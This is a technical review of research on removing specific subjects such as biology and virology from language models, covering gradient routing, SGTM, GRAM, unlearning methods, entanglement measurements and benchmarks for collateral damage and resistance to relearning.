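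A test of how easily models learn from biology papers should include the model with filtering alone, to separate slow learning caused by suppression from slow learning caused by missing background knowledge. The result is hard to predict because nobody has established why suppression slows the learning of medicine, or whether it changes features the model also uses for biology.

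## Confining a subject to removable parts of the network

Filtering withholds the target text, and DETER trains against some of it. A developer can also let the model learn from all the text, direct what it learns about the target into a small set of weights, and then delete those weights. The collateral damage depends on what else those weights store.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. In ordinary training, each piece of text changes every weight that contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that the developer chooses for each piece of text. A 0 blocks that part of the network from learning from that text, so the developer controls which text changes which weights.

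In their largest test, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biosecurity papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so it initially hurt performance on general text more than on the target. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web pages to repair it, and briefly on two of the papers to see if it could relearn the subject. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above the original on the papers and 0.03 above it on web pages.

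A reader pointed out under the post announcing *Gradient Routing* that this comparison was uneven, because the repair used 32 different examples while the relearning repeated the same two papers ten times. The researchers accepted the criticism and retrained on the original mix of text instead. The loss on web pages returned almost to its old value, but the loss on the papers stayed about 0.1 higher.

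Cloud and colleagues wrote that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claimed only that gradient routing might make the trade-off more efficient. Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how entangled abilities can be. A network trained to compress and redraw only half of the digits could also redraw the others, which it had never seen. To keep the two halves apart, they had to penalize the network's internal activity as well as route the gradients.

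Later work has also applied routing to finished models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it with removable adapters to confine unwanted behaviour rather than a subject.

### How SGTM works

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less damaging version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It relies on the structure of a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a small network of hidden units, which processes the result.

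In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block for the target. Training then treated each piece of text in one of three ways:

- If a classifier had labelled the text as target material, the whole network made the prediction. The program calculated the gradient for every weight, then set it to zero for all but the reserved weights, so only those learned.
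- If the text belonged to a sample of clearly unrelated material, the program switched the reserved weights off before the prediction. The other weights learned to manage without them.
- On all remaining text, the program trained the whole network normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The older method blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network. This also distorted the updates to other weights, and target text could still change some weights outside the reserved area. SGTM calculates the full gradient first, then discards part of it. In a comparison on Wikipedia articles, the older method's finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through training.

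On labelled target text, SGTM replaces the usual step −ηg_T with one that is zero for every weight the developer will keep. The text therefore cannot distort those weights, but any harmless knowledge found only in that text is lost, as it is with filtering. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects.

### Absorption and leakage

Gradient routing can also confine what a model learns from unlabelled text on the target subject. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their explanation, labelled text first builds features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole subject. The network then uses those features to predict unlabelled text on the subject, which lowers its error. Because less error remains to correct, training does less to build the same features in the other weights.

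Absorption requires the reserved weights to be active while the model reads unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, sends each text through only one of several separate modules. DEMix didn't confine the target at all when some labels were missing.

Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They turned off all masking, fed the model new stories and measured how strongly each story would change each set of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, as expected under absorption. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

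They also measured how much the surviving weights learned from unlabelled Spanish. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then defined

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the removable parts were deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two counts, 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

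Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. But larger models also trained on more text, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean that less leaked in total. Deleting weights can also make some words extremely improbable, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues normally adjusted the probability of each token to compensate, but they did not do so when measuring leakage, so the true leakage may be higher.

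Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, because many of its words appear nowhere else. Even so, the remaining English ability was only about as good as that of a model 80 per cent of the way through training on data with 99 per cent of the Spanish filtered out. Shilov and colleagues did not measure leakage for biology.

### Biology in Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology, the target, made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The adjacent domains were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. General knowledge covered culture, geography, and history and society. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one label, so articles labelled as other subjects could still contain some biology.

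They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed the adjacent domains. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data were trained on more text about other subjects. They converted each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it, as Rathi and Radford did. A penalty of 38 per cent means the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 62 per cent of the compute. A penalty that large can correspond to a small difference in loss.

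| Measure | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute penalty on biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Compute penalty on adjacent domains | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| Compute penalty on general knowledge | −10% | 5% | −15% |
| Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The penalty on adjacent subjects was more than seven times the general penalty of 5 per cent. On those subjects, SGTM falls about halfway between the two filters. The strict filter is easy to beat there because it removes the adjacent articles by design. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM reduced the biology the model retained from 5 to 1 per cent in compute terms, but it also reduced what the model kept of the adjacent domains from 93 to 62 per cent.

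Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the adjacent domains. This compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models at earlier stages of training. That is a fair test of selectivity, but the weak filter would give a developer with a fixed budget a model that is clearly better at medicine and chemistry. SGTM might need about 50 per cent more compute to match it on those subjects, if its disadvantage stayed proportionally the same.

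SGTM and the weak filter both kept the biology articles from training the weights that remained, so the loss of those articles cannot explain the gap between the two methods. Some of the gap is a general slowdown, because SGTM was also 15 points behind the weak filter on general knowledge. The rest may come from absorption. An article on kidney disease has to explain some physiology, and the network can use the reserved weights to predict those passages. When the developer deletes the reserved weights, the network loses the physiology stored in them.

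Whether that counts as collateral damage depends on what was in the passages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM removed the biology in medical articles and kept the rest. However, their loss covers all the words in an article, so it doesn't show whether the model lost only physiology or also the names and uses of drugs. Testing the model on medical passages without biology would help settle this.

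They repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target, and history, biography and transport as the adjacent domains. The pattern was similar, so it isn't limited to biology.

### How hard the biology was to recover

To test resistance to relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text until the biology loss matched an unfiltered model's. This took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, for an unfiltered model to which RMU had been applied after training, and 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, for the SGTM model.

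Most of SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU comes from never having taught biology to the surviving weights, which is also why the weakly filtered model took 325 steps to relearn it. SGTM resisted relearning for about 8 per cent longer than the weak filter but damaged adjacent subjects much more. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with less-trained filtered models that matched it on general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

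The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of all the biology text in the original training data. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up, probably in large part because the tests were different. Their unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so fine-tuning on papers also taught the filtered model a style of writing that the unfiltered model had seen little of. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of articles. The token counts from the two experiments therefore can't be compared as measures of resistance.

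Shilov and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models on medicine or chemistry alone, so it is unknown whether SGTM also slows the learning of adjacent subjects.

### Keeping the removable weights for trusted users

A developer could keep the full model for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory, and give everyone else the version without the reserved weights. Standard SGTM is poorly suited to this because the full model is also weak on the reserved subject. The Wikipedia model had an 85 per cent compute penalty on biology even before deletion, because so few weights could learn from biology articles.

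When Shilov and colleagues reserved more hidden units and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30 per cent. After deletion it was 88 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the weak filter. Approved users therefore got a much better biology model, while other users could access somewhat more biology.

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, for this purpose and published it in July 2026. It adds a separate removable module for each subject to every block of the network. With four subjects, the output of a layer is

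core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h)

where h stands for the numbers entering the layer, the core is the large permanent part, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run therefore yields 16 possible models.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it with a probability the developer sets. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. Sometimes the program also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work both with and without it.

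Both settings affect collateral damage. In a small model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from the target topics, from never to always. Performance on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97 of an ordinary model's, but performance on the removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Both gains came from joint training, and in this experiment general stories could not benefit without the removed topics also benefiting to some extent. If a module was on during all general training, the core came to depend on it, and deleting all the modules cut general performance to 0.79.

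### The compute ratio

Those figures are compute ratios. Roland and colleagues first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and the other letters are constants chosen to match the record. For any other model, they use the curve to find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss. Then

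compute ratio = that step / the step for the ordinary model's final loss

If the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps and reached the tested model's loss at step 12,000, the ratio is 0.6. A good result is a ratio near 1 on retained subjects and a low ratio on removed subjects. The ratio is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, so 0.5 corresponds to a twofold slowdown. The ratio can exceed 1 if the tested model does better than the ordinary one.

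### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The 16 billion tokens of general data were 83 per cent educational web pages, 15 per cent computer code and 1 per cent scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp, a less common programming language, stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the part of the core beside it. The core learned from half of the special-subject batches.

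Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four trained on general text plus a single subject each. GRAM came close to matching them on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and used a fifth of the training compute. Adding LoRA adapters to a filtered model worked about as well, but performance fell when several adapters were switched on at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

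To test whether the removal would last, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, stopping when the model's loss was lowest. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give all possible next tokens similar probabilities on target text, lost most of its effect.

GRAM's removal was far from complete, however. In a version with 200 million parameters, the compute ratio on removed subjects was still about 0.7, meaning that the model predicted specialist papers and Lisp as well as an ordinary model that had done 70 per cent of its training. The Wikipedia model's ratio on biology was only 0.01. GRAM kept so much partly because Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so a web page about viruses counted as general text and was used to train the core. Removing a subject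 therefore took away only what the specialist collections had added. This makes low collateral damage easier to achieve, because introductory virology, which ordinary biology also needs, stayed in the core.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at the same seven model sizes they had used to test filtering, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In every case they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models. Its ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, while its ratio on general text stayed near 1.

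The falling ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The trend is therefore less reassuring to a developer who is worried about what a model can do, rather than how far it lags behind an ordinary model.

Larger models also recovered less of the removed ability under fine-tuning, and Anthropic describes bypassing the protection as relatively harder and more expensive at larger sizes. But the attacker had half a million tokens at every size, which was more than a fifth of the original text on a removed subject for the smallest model and about 0.2 per cent of it for the largest. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving the attacker relatively less text. Roland and colleagues did not measure how many tokens would restore the full ability.

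The largest model also did better on virology, the subject it kept, than the trend suggested. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, which strengthened the training of the modules at that size. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

### When half the labels are missing

In these tests, every text had a label giving its source. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, using models with 400 million parameters, LoRA and filtering both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the four special subjects. GRAM kept all its modules on whenever a label was missing, and its ratio after deletion was 0.60, as would be expected from absorption. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering, so GRAM removed the subjects better but lost about 3 per cent more of the compute spent on general text.

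Roland and colleagues had to make each module about an eighth of its usual width for this to work well. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or ambiguous texts. Those texts may resemble the labelled ones less and so be harder to absorb. The summary of GRAM lists this as an open question.

A filtered model with perfect labels had a ratio of 0.92 on general text, lower than any of the models with missing labels. Roland and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled specialist text had improved those models' general performance. If so, removing about 1 per cent of the training data can noticeably reduce performance on general text. But a model filtered with full labels scored 0.99 on general text in the 800-million-parameter test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

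### What GRAM did to neighbouring subjects

Roland and colleagues did not test GRAM on any adjacent subject separately. Their score for general text pools web pages, code and papers. The web pages include some ordinary biology, and the papers may include physics close to nuclear physics. As with an average MMLU score, the pooled score could hide a large loss in one subject.

The scores for retained special subjects show that a model can keep virology while losing nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp. Those subjects have little in common with virology, so the scores don't show whether removing a subject spares closely related ones. Testing that would mean removing virology and measuring what the model still knows about immunology or cell biology.

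Removing the virology module may damage the model's ability to read biomedical research of any kind, because the module may hold much of what the model learned about reading it. The virology collection came from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical papers, and the general data included no other papers from that archive. In one sentence about the herpes virus, removing the module made the word "expression" much harder to predict, and the word refers there to gene expression, a basic idea throughout biology. This example is weak evidence, because Roland and colleagues chose the sentence as an illustration, and filtering and unlearning had a similar effect on it.

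GRAM's core learned from half of the virology batches, whereas SGTM's surviving weights learned from none of the labelled biology. That may have left more of the shared knowledge in the core, and would also help explain why so much virology remained. Scoring the existing GRAM models on biomedical papers about other subjects, with the virology module on and off, would measure the collateral damage without any new training.

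## Six models that differ in how entangled biology is

Comparing filtering, suppression and gradient routing cannot show whether entanglement itself causes collateral damage, because the methods differ in too many ways. Wybitul and colleagues therefore trained six language models on the same text, separating biology from other subjects to a different degree in each, and applied the same unlearning methods to all six.

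### Earlier tests changed what the model had to forget

Most earlier researchers kept the model fixed and compared targets. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) used image classifiers and picked groups of 3,000 training images whose internal representations had low, medium or high overlap with those of the other images. Every unlearning method they tested did worse with high overlap than with low. But the groups contained different images, which the network may also have memorised to different degrees, and Zhao and colleagues found that most methods have more trouble with memorised images.

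Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared how erasing different concepts from an image generator affected similar ones. For each erased concept they estimated κ, the share of its activations that lie close to those of some similar concept. κ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. The model kept 32 per cent of its accuracy on similar concepts after an aggressive method called STEREO erased castles, but only 2 per cent after it erased dogs. The trend was much weaker in a second set of five erased concepts, from snakes to cars, where the share of accuracy kept on similar concepts, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65 to 59 per cent as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

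They also derived a lower limit on the damage:

average shift in the activations for other concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and L is the most the chance of drawing a concept can change per unit of shift. The proof assumes that if a fraction κ of the target's activations overlap with other concepts, then at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts fall in that overlap. This is doubtful for retained abilities as a whole. Dogs may overlap almost completely with puppies and labradors, but those are a tiny part of what an image generator can draw. The limit is more believable for the target's close neighbours.

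In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made language models forget 100 different sets of Wikipedia passages. With gradient ascent on a model with eight billion parameters, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. They could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning, mainly by comparing the texts to be forgotten with the test texts.

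All three studies fit the idea that entanglement causes damage. But similar texts have words, facts and style in common, so comparing targets cannot separate the effect of shared structure in the network from the effect of similar data.

### Six versions of one model

Wybitul and colleagues used the same design as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, with 254-million-parameter models and the same adjacent domains, such as medicine and chemistry. The six models differed only in p, the percentage of training steps that used SGTM, which was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. SGTM lets labelled biology text change only a small reserved set of weights.

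The SGTM steps always came last, so the model with p = 20 trained normally for the first 80 per cent of its steps. Scattering the SGTM steps through training would have separated biology strongly even at a low p, because the reserved weights also absorb biology from text that SGTM does not mask.

SGTM normally ends by deleting the reserved weights. Wybitul and colleagues kept them so that every model still had some biology knowledge to remove, and gave the unlearning methods no information about which weights were reserved.

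### How far apart the subjects are

To measure separation, they took 1,024 test texts for each pair of domains and averaged the model's last-layer activations over each text. They then scaled each average to length 1. This represents each text as a point and each domain as a cloud of points.

The Variance Entanglement Score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, compares the width of the clouds with the distance between them. Let μ_R be the centre of the retained cloud, μ_S the centre of the target cloud and μ the centre of all the points together. The score is

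(mean of ‖retained point − μ_R‖² + mean of ‖target point − μ_S‖²) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)

A higher score means more entanglement. For example, suppose the points lie on a line, with retained texts at 0 and 2 and target texts at 4 and 6. The centres are 1 and 5, and the overall centre is 3. The top of the fraction is 1 + 1 = 2, the bottom is ½(4 + 4) = 4, and the score is 0.5. If the target texts move to 2 and 4, each group is as spread out as before but the centres are half as far apart, so the score rises to 2.

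This score doesn't account for the shape of the clouds, so two clouds with the same centre count as completely entangled even if one forms a ring around the other. Wybitul and colleagues therefore added two measures that can detect such differences. Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points so that differences in shape also move the averages, then measures the distance between the averages. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and calculates how far the points of one cloud would have to move along each line to match the other.

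On all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as p increased. Most of the change came between p = 40 and p = 60, so the models form two groups of three, one more entangled and one more separated. On a logarithmic scale, biology separated about two-thirds as much from the adjacent domains as from the rest. These measures describe representations in one layer, so they do not directly measure how many weights or processing pathways the subjects share.

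### What it cost to forget biology

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while it trains normally on retained text. It concentrates on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on retained text while it pushes the weights away from their original values. Its objective contains no biology text, so the model forgets whatever the retained text does not hold in place.
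- RMU scrambles the model's activations on biology text.

They tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. None of the methods trained on the adjacent domains, which were used only for testing.

An unlearning method can look harmless because it has removed very little, so Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4. This rise means that a model's probability for the correct token has fallen by about a third on average. The table compares the most entangled model (p = 0) with the most separated ones.

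| Method | Rise in retained loss | Rise in adjacent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large in the most entangled model | About 4 times as large |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as large, with overlapping error ranges | Same direction, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where each of the three more separated models lost less than any of the three more entangled ones. Separation also reduced the damage to adjacent subjects about as much as it reduced the damage to other subjects, although biology had moved less far from the adjacent ones.

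With RMU, retained loss rose about a hundredth as much as with weight divergence regularisation, so the fourfold difference is between two very small rises. The model with p = 20 also did about as well as the separated models, although its representations were among the more entangled. The adjacent domains were damaged more than the other retained subjects, but with RMU the damage was still too small to rank the models.

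### How strong the causal evidence is

The six models were trained on the same text and went through the same unlearning, so some must have lost less than others because of differences in the models themselves. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

One such property is how much biology the models knew at the start. Labelled biology text could change few weights during the SGTM steps, so the models with more of those steps probably learned less biology. They probably also knew less at the end, because Wybitul and colleagues measured the rise of 0.4 from each model's own starting loss. It is not obvious which way this biases the comparison. It would help to also compare the models at the same final biology loss.

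SGTM also trains the model to handle other subjects with the reserved weights switched off. If unlearning mainly damages the reserved weights, this training might be why the model stays good at other subjects, whether or not their representations overlap with biology's. A test would be to separate the representations another way, for example with a training penalty on overlap and no reserved weights. If unlearning biology still did less damage to other subjects, entanglement would be a much more likely cause.

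The number of models is also small. The five random seeds cover variation in unlearning but not in pretraining, because there was only one model for each value of p. If separation made no difference, the three more separated models would all come out ahead of the other three by chance one time in 20. The agreement between methods adds some confidence, but less than three independent experiments would, because all the methods started from the same six models.

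The experiment gives good evidence that training a model to keep biology separate means removing it later does less collateral damage, at least in models of this size. Lower entanglement is the most natural explanation, though not the only one.

This result about unlearning may not carry over to non-learnability, because Wybitul and colleagues did not retrain the models on biology afterwards. An attacker might need more text to reteach biology to a separated model, since it would share less structure between biology and its other subjects. But the reserved weights are still there, and if unlearning has only disabled them superficially, a little fine-tuning might restore them.

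### Facts with many connections

Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied entanglement among the facts a model is supposed to forget. They drew a network of links between people, places and things in the Harry Potter books, and another for United States senators from 2000 to 2010. Two names are linked if they appear together in the source text. Each question then gets a score:

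sum over the names in the question of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps)

where "steps" is the number of links from that name to the nearest of a few central ones. A question scores highly if it mentions many well-connected names.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters did better on high-scoring questions, which cover more connected facts. The correlations between score and accuracy were 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, retraining the model to give generic answers, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other combined gradient ascent on the target with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. It reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject, so the models now tended to do worse on more connected facts than on less connected ones.

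Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact relies on weights shared with many other facts targeted for unlearning, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. By the same reasoning, retained facts that use those weights should be damaged too, but the study measured only the targeted facts. Whether connections protect a fact or make it easier to damage also seems to depend on the unlearning method, so damage cannot be predicted from the number of connections alone.

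The links come from the source text, and nobody checked whether they match shared structure inside the models. Shah and colleagues tried to establish causation by rewriting questions to name more or fewer people. Adding names raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 69 per cent after the first method and lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. But the test changed the questions, not the model, so an extra name may simply have acted as a clue, or as a trigger for whatever the model had learned to suppress.

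Another of their results conflicts with a simple causal reading. Rephrasing questions as if an authority were asking raised the average score, which under that reading should have reduced recall after gradient ascent, but recall rose in all eight cases, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

### Where knowledge is stored and what it shares

Entanglement is easy to confuse with localisation, which is about where a network stores a piece of knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), for example, compares edits to different parts of a model to test the hypothesis that editing the layers that look up a fact works better than editing those that later extract the answer. Two subjects can be stored in different weights and still depend on the same processing elsewhere in the network.

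Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew in advance where specific knowledge was stored. They taught the models personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

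Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well its weight changes identified the weights that held the forgotten details. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they included an "oracle" method, for which they specified the weights to change. The table shows results for email addresses in a model with one billion parameters. The last two columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still produced.

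| Method | Location score | Details to forget | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

AlphaEdit damaged both sets of details about equally, although they were stored in different weights. Separate storage evidently does not protect retained knowledge from a method that cannot find the right weights. SimNPO could not find them either, yet it kept every retained detail, so a method can spare similar facts without locating the weights precisely. However, SimNPO damaged the model's general abilities more than the oracle did.

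In preliminary tests, some methods also unlearned poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same type, such as two sets of email addresses, so Boglioni and colleagues always paired different types. Two sets of email addresses probably share much of the processing that recognises the question and produces the answer, even when the addresses themselves are stored in different weights.

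These results are relevant to the six Wikipedia models because SGTM changes both where biology is stored and how much structure it shares. The unlearning methods that Wybitul and colleagues used had no information about where biology was stored, and existing methods did not find the right weights in LACUNA, so location alone is a less likely explanation for the lower damage. But the weights in LACUNA were scattered at random, whereas SGTM's reserved weights form whole attention heads and hidden units that respond strongly to biology, so an unlearning method may find them without being given their location. Measuring how much each method changed the reserved weights in the six models would show whether the methods found them.

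## How to measure whether the damage is specific

Wybitul and colleagues compared their models after an equal rise in biology loss, and they tested medicine and chemistry separately from other subjects. Most researchers report less, usually one score for the target and one average for everything else. Two methods can get the same two scores while doing very different amounts of damage to subjects closely related to the target.

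### Averages and broad exams

As Li and colleagues' tests of CUT showed, an average over a broad exam can hide large losses in one or two subjects.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. In 82 per cent of them, researchers tested the model with separate sets of questions about the forgotten and retained material. Thaker and colleagues also reprinted the scores Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B before and after RMU, the later version of CUT.

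| Exam | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

The virology score fell to the level of guessing, but how much of that loss is collateral damage depends on how much of virology the method was meant to remove. Thaker and colleagues point out that if the retained questions overlap with the material to be forgotten, a method that works should lower the score on them. Exam scores alone are not enough to distinguish that intended loss from needless damage.

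Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, made specificity one of four criteria for judging erasure. The others were that the model no longer knows the target, still writes fluently when someone asks about it, and withstands adversarial prompts. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own predictions. For text on the target, it trains the model towards

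original probability × (probability if a novice is writing / probability if an expert is writing)^η

where η sets the strength. The model computes the two probabilities in the fraction after reading an opening line that presents the writer as a novice or an expert.

Gandikota and colleagues measured specificity with MMLU and MT-Bench. On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU removed similar amounts of biosecurity knowledge, leaving scores of 29.7 and 30.5 per cent. RMU did slightly less damage to the MMLU average, which fell from 58.5 per cent to 57.5 with RMU and 56.6 with ELM. But ELM did less damage to harmless MMLU subjects related to the target, although Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that it still harms adjacent concepts.

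Some recent papers report results for the adjacent domain separately. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026), for example, gives one score for general knowledge and another for a harmless neighbouring domain.

### Relatives of the target

Researchers who edit single facts in a finished model often test neighbouring facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, they can check whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. RWKU, an unlearning benchmark, similarly requires a model to forget 200 celebrities and still answer questions about closely connected subjects. According to Thaker and colleagues, the methods tested in the RWKU paper could not do both well. They also object that RWKU names the people to forget without specifying any text, so nobody can say how much a model that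 had really forgotten those people should know about the connected subjects.

A hierarchy of concepts gives a more systematic choice of neighbours. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT from YAGO, a public database of things and the relations between them. It has 394 concepts arranged like a family tree. "Rivers" sits below "water bodies", beside "oceans" and above "the Nile". They made models refuse questions about one concept at a time, then measured

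- generalisation, the share of questions about the concept's descendants that the model refuses
- specificity, the share of questions about its ancestors and siblings that the model still answers.

A model told to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but answer ones about oceans. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity when a question seems to be about the target concept.

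| Technique | Target questions refused | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 97.4% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Activation steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |

Both specificity and generalisation scores are needed, because a model can get perfect specificity by answering everything or perfect generalisation by refusing everything. All three techniques made the model refuse at least a fifth of the questions about relatives. With one prompting technique, Gemma-2 2B refused 97.6 per cent of questions about descendants but answered only 23.3 per cent of those about ancestors and siblings.

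Specificity was lower for narrow concepts than for broad ones, and also lower for combinations of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks. Fine-tuning on refusals had an average specificity of only 47.7 per cent for these combinations. This matters because dangerous subjects are often narrow combinations too, such as making a particular virus spread more easily.

SELECT measures refusal, which is a poor guide to what a model knows. Vasisht and colleagues detected refusals mainly by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that answered questions about oceans with nonsense would still have scored well on specificity. SELECT's family tree of concepts also reflects how people classify things. Saha and colleagues' results with image generators suggest that networks often divide concepts differently, so damage may spread to concepts far away in the tree.

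### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

The ability closest to a harmful one is sometimes a harmless use of the same concept. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) collected 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 such concepts, including cybersecurity and social engineering. In each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answer and GPT-5 wrote a harmless one on the same concept.

They fine-tuned models on both halves and then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half. Another language model scored the replies to new questions for helpfulness and harmfulness. The contextual separation is

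helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

They also trained a reference model on the harmless half alone. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
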